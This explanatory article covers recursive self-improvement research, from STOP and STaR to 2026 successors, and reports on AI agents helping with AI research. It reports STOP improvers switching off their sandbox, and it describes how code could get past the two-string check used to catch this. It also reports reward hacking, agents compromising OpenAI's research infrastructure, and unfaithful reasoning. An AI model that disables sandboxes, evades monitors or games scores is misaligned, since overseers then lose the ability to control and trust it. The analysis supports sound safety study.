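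After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The changes included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts before choosing the best. The improvement carried over to Polyglot, a separate programming benchmark that the system had not used to select this agent. The agent scored 28.9% there, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

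The model's weights, the benchmarks and the rules for managing the archive all stayed fixed. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agents could not affect how the system produced the next ones. The gains in that run soon tapered off. This is better evidence of effective recursion than STOP provides, because STOP's baseline comparisons measure only how well improvers handle ordinary tasks.

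*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) recounts that the developers of a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that even an agent's current programming score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. Their system therefore estimates that potential from the agent's descendants, an idea close to the coin-toss measure in STOP's appendix.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other programs of this kind, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), such systems differ in what they rewrite, but they accept a rewrite either on the model's own judgment or because a single overall score improved. Those that rely on a score can therefore be misled by a flaw in it, as STOP was.

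### Two successors from 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine still used a fixed, human-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. They developed the modifying part of their system on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then used it to produce agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It remained effective on the new task, and in a further test nearly all of the benefit came from the modifying part rather than the task-solving part. This suggests that the system had learned something general about making improvements. The researchers caution that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

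*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AIDE², which deals with two of STOP's other weaknesses. It gives every candidate agent the same dollar budget for a task, so no agent can win by spending more. It also selects agents by their scores on private data that they never see while working.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising its score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The seven acceptances are weak evidence, since noise alone would produce about four in 99 attempts, and two further runs accepted only two and four. The results on four outside benchmarks are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. The rate of reward hacking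 on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had not selected for this.

However, in the main run the human-designed agent did all the rewriting, not the improved agents, and it used a stronger model than the agents it rewrote. When Srikanth and colleagues later had one of the improved agents do the rewriting, it also produced accepted rewrites, but they could not tell whether it did better than the human-designed agent.

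### How STOP and its successors answer the four questions

| Question | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is changed? | The improver's code | The coding agent's code | The research agent's code |
| Does the changed thing carry out the next round? | Yes, using the same fixed model | Yes, using a fixed model and fixed archive rules | Not in the main run |
| What judges success? | Average score on a set of tasks | Programming benchmarks | Private scores on research tasks |
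| Do the gains shrink, hold or grow? | Unclear: the mean rises for three rounds with GPT-4 and falls with weaker models | Unclear: the best score rises over 80 rounds | Unclear: seven accepted rewrites in the longest sequence |

The answer to the second question is more clearly "yes" for STOP than for STaR, because the new improver controls how the next round searches. But GPT-4 writes every candidate and doesn't get better at writing them.

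Three rounds are too few to establish a trend in the gains, and an accuracy score cannot rise above 100% however good the improver becomes. The rewrites suggest that the gains may be shrinking. Zelikman and colleagues observed that later changes tended to be less creative, often refining an existing idea by storing earlier results or adjusting the temperature. There were exceptions. In one run of ten rounds, the improver first alternated between cautious and adventurous searches in the seventh round, and in the eighth it began to track which kind was working better.

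## What the authors and others say about an intelligence explosion

None of the three papers predicts an intelligence explosion, and only STOP discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI) directly. Its authors, Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Kalai, argue in their ethics and impact statements that the benefits of studying RSI in this form outweigh the risks.

### The case for publishing STOP

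Zelikman and colleagues point out that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They concede that this could change. OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune some of its closed models, meaning train them further on the customer's own examples, and someone could add that step to the loop. STaR, published the year before, was already a way to fine-tune a model on its own output.

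They also did not believe STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand. If so, STOP gave people who want to misuse AI nothing they could not already get. The paper doesn't test this belief against expert-built scaffolds, and the authors claimed it only for the time of writing. It no longer holds for all of STOP's successors, as AIDE²'s results against a human-designed agent show.

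Weak open models were another barrier in 2023. Zelikman and colleagues thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any of them, so anyone using it depended on a company such as OpenAI for a strong model. That barrier has largely gone. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists recent work on self-improving coding agents, including a score of 78.3% on a set of real software problems with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

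A third argument is that people can read code, which makes unwanted behaviour easier to find in a scaffold than in a model's weights. The four authors cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who made the same point about scaffolding in general. For example, anyone who knows Python can see a line that switches off a sandbox. Zelikman and colleagues described GPT-4's ways of switching off the sandbox as simplistic and easy to detect, and they searched for only two strings, "use_sandbox=False" and "exec(". A more capable model could write code that has the same effect but contains neither string, for example by storing the value False under another name and passing that name to the function.

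Readable code is also only part of the system. It shows what the scaffold sends to the model and what it does with the reply, but not why the model replied as it did. And someone has to keep track of the code as it changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that an auditor can check whether a system's range of possible scaffolds is fixed or growing only if the developers keep the scaffold as an itemised record with numbered versions. A system that rewrites itself thousands of times may leave a record too long for anyone to read.

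The four authors' argument that researchers should encounter these problems early has held up best. They preferred to see them first with GPT-4 in a simplified setting, before more powerful models caused them in real use. By 2026, more powerful models were causing them in real use. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. STOP had shown three years earlier, with little harm, that programs selected for high scores may ignore limits that nothing enforces.

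The paper's conclusion also warns that people may misjudge what a future model can do if they test it only with weak scaffolding. STOP's results on 3SAT show that an evaluator who had tried GPT-4 only with the seed improver would have badly underestimated it. The results also make the first argument less reassuring, because a model's useful abilities can grow a great deal while its weights stay fixed.

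### Quiet-STaR and unfaithful reasoning

Zelikman wrote Quiet-STaR with a different group of co-authors, and its ethics statement does not mention RSI. The statement raises two concerns and notes that many of the same questions apply to STaR. The first is faithfulness, since nobody can be sure that the reasoning a model writes reflects the computation that produced its answer. The second is that nothing in the method prevents harmful or biased reasoning if it improves the model's predictions. The reward makes this a practical problem, because if a web page relies on a stereotype, a thought that repeats the stereotype may help the model predict the next sentence, and training will then reinforce that thought.

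The first concern limits where the argument for readable code applies. The code of a STOP improver determines what the improver does. A rationale is also readable, but the model may reach its answer in a way the rationale doesn't describe. The Quiet-STaR team expected the model's thoughts to be at least partly understandable because the same model writes ordinary text, but the training didn't require them to be. If someone added fine-tuning to STOP, part of each improvement would be in the weights, and a person reading the code would miss it.

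Quiet-STaR tested only one model, with 7 billion weights, but expects the same techniques to bring disproportionately larger gains in a better one. The paper does not connect this prediction to an intelligence explosion. If the pattern also held from one round of training to the next, each improvement would make the next one larger, unlike in the example where every gain is half the last. But the prediction compares different starting models, and a larger model at the start of training is not the same as a small model after several rounds. Several of Quiet-STaR's own training curves also rose and then fell.

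### What Goodman and Zelikman said later

Noah Goodman, who co-wrote STaR and Quiet-STaR, went further in July 2024. He was commenting for Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, which reported that an OpenAI project resembled STaR. According to Reuters, Goodman said that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence. He called this "both exciting and terrifying" and said that people would have serious things to think about if progress continued in that direction. Goodman had no connection with OpenAI and did not know the project, but his remarks are not an outside assessment of STaR, because he co-wrote it.

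The Quiet-STaR paper gives a reason to take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Training a model on reasoning that people wrote offers no clear way to get it to solve problems that are too hard for people. A model that writes its own reasoning doesn't have this limit, provided that something can check its answers. STaR used known answers, but the check need not come from a person, since a computer can verify a formal proof that no human could have found.

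Mathematics now provides examples of AI producing new results in this way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, which shows how much depends on the checking. Many other questions, such as whether a policy is wise, have no comparable test. Passing human level would also not be an intelligence explosion, since a model could then level off.

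Zelikman later said, in an October 2025 interview on the podcast *No Priors* and through humans&, that models should empower people, not replace them. This view about what developers should build does not commit him to any opinion on how far or how fast AI could improve itself.

### How other researchers interpret the papers

Few people have published arguments about whether STOP leads towards an intelligence explosion. Most papers that cite it describe the method in only a sentence or two, and their descriptions differ. *Dalek* (2026), which proposes a design for self-modifying agents, describes STOP as a "minimal form" of the RSI loop. *DARWIN* (2026) likens STOP's principles to those of a Gödel machine, but that comparison is misleading because STOP proves nothing about its rewrites.

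The case for treating the papers as early steps towards an intelligence explosion starts with the claim, in STOP's conclusion, that a language model can optimise itself without changing its weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* points out that scaffolds are computer programs, and that a general programming language can express any procedure a computer can carry out. In principle, then, such a system could try any strategy that can be computed.

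Later researchers also built on STOP and removed some of its restrictions. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) describes STOP as one of two systems that motivated the Darwin Gödel Machine's stronger requirement that every new agent be able to make further changes itself. Later results were also more practical. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that a similar program, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, raised its score on a sample of real software problems from 17% to 53%. The remaining restriction is that the model is fixed, and STaR shows one way to remove it. A system that used STOP to rewrite its scaffold and STaR to train its model could change both, and an improvement in either might help improve the other.

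The methods can be seen as bounded optimisation because each searches for a better score within limits that people set. STOP describes its unchanged language model as a fundamental limitation. Adding STaR would train the model but would not necessarily remove the limits. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that unbounded improvement requires the evaluation to develop along with the weights, whereas STaR trains against a fixed set of questions and answers.

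Experimental evidence also supports this view. *Dalek* cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that compared automatic scaffold improvement with simpler methods that let the model do more work on each problem, for example by making more attempts. Both approaches received the same feedback and amount of computation. Automatic improvement did not consistently do better, and its gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. This suggests that extra computation can explain a good part of the gains reported for such systems, possibly including STOP's gains on new tasks, though it does not rule out real improvements in search.

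Zelikman's experiments are better described as bounded optimisation than as early steps towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). The argument that they were early steps depends mostly on later systems, and on a combination of methods that none of the three papers tried. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* takes a similar position on the whole field, saying that current systems improve themselves within defined objectives and benchmarks, while fully open-ended RSI "remains a grand challenge".

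### AI that does AI research

The most discussed route to an explosion is now a larger loop, in which AI agents help a company's researchers build its next models. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI.

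These percentages refer to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. The choice of tasks also changed between March and October, which could account for some of the rise, because agents are much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of checks from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to about 47%, even if the agents had not improved.

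Even so, the OpenAI figures describe agents with a wider scope than the systems in the three papers. STaR never changed its training algorithm and STOP never changed its model, but research agents can work on both, as well as on the data and the tests. Such agents may already have contributed to the method used to train a later model. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is testimony from a few employees, who also complained about the agents' research judgment.

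A second advantage is that researchers can look for an effect on the pace of progress itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

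Faster research alone is not an intelligence explosion, and a single estimate of 1.9 does not show whether the speed-up holds or grows from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's September report gives a reason for caution: as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. If agents instantly completed half of all research work and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

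By the same arithmetic, progress could also accelerate late. At 90% automation the work would go ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times, so the last tasks to be automated would matter most. People still largely do those tasks. The September report states that people set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed human intervention at least once. Limited computing power may also slow research, however much of the work agents can do.

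OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the September report says that the company should not necessarily pursue rapid RSI, and that OpenAI does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.
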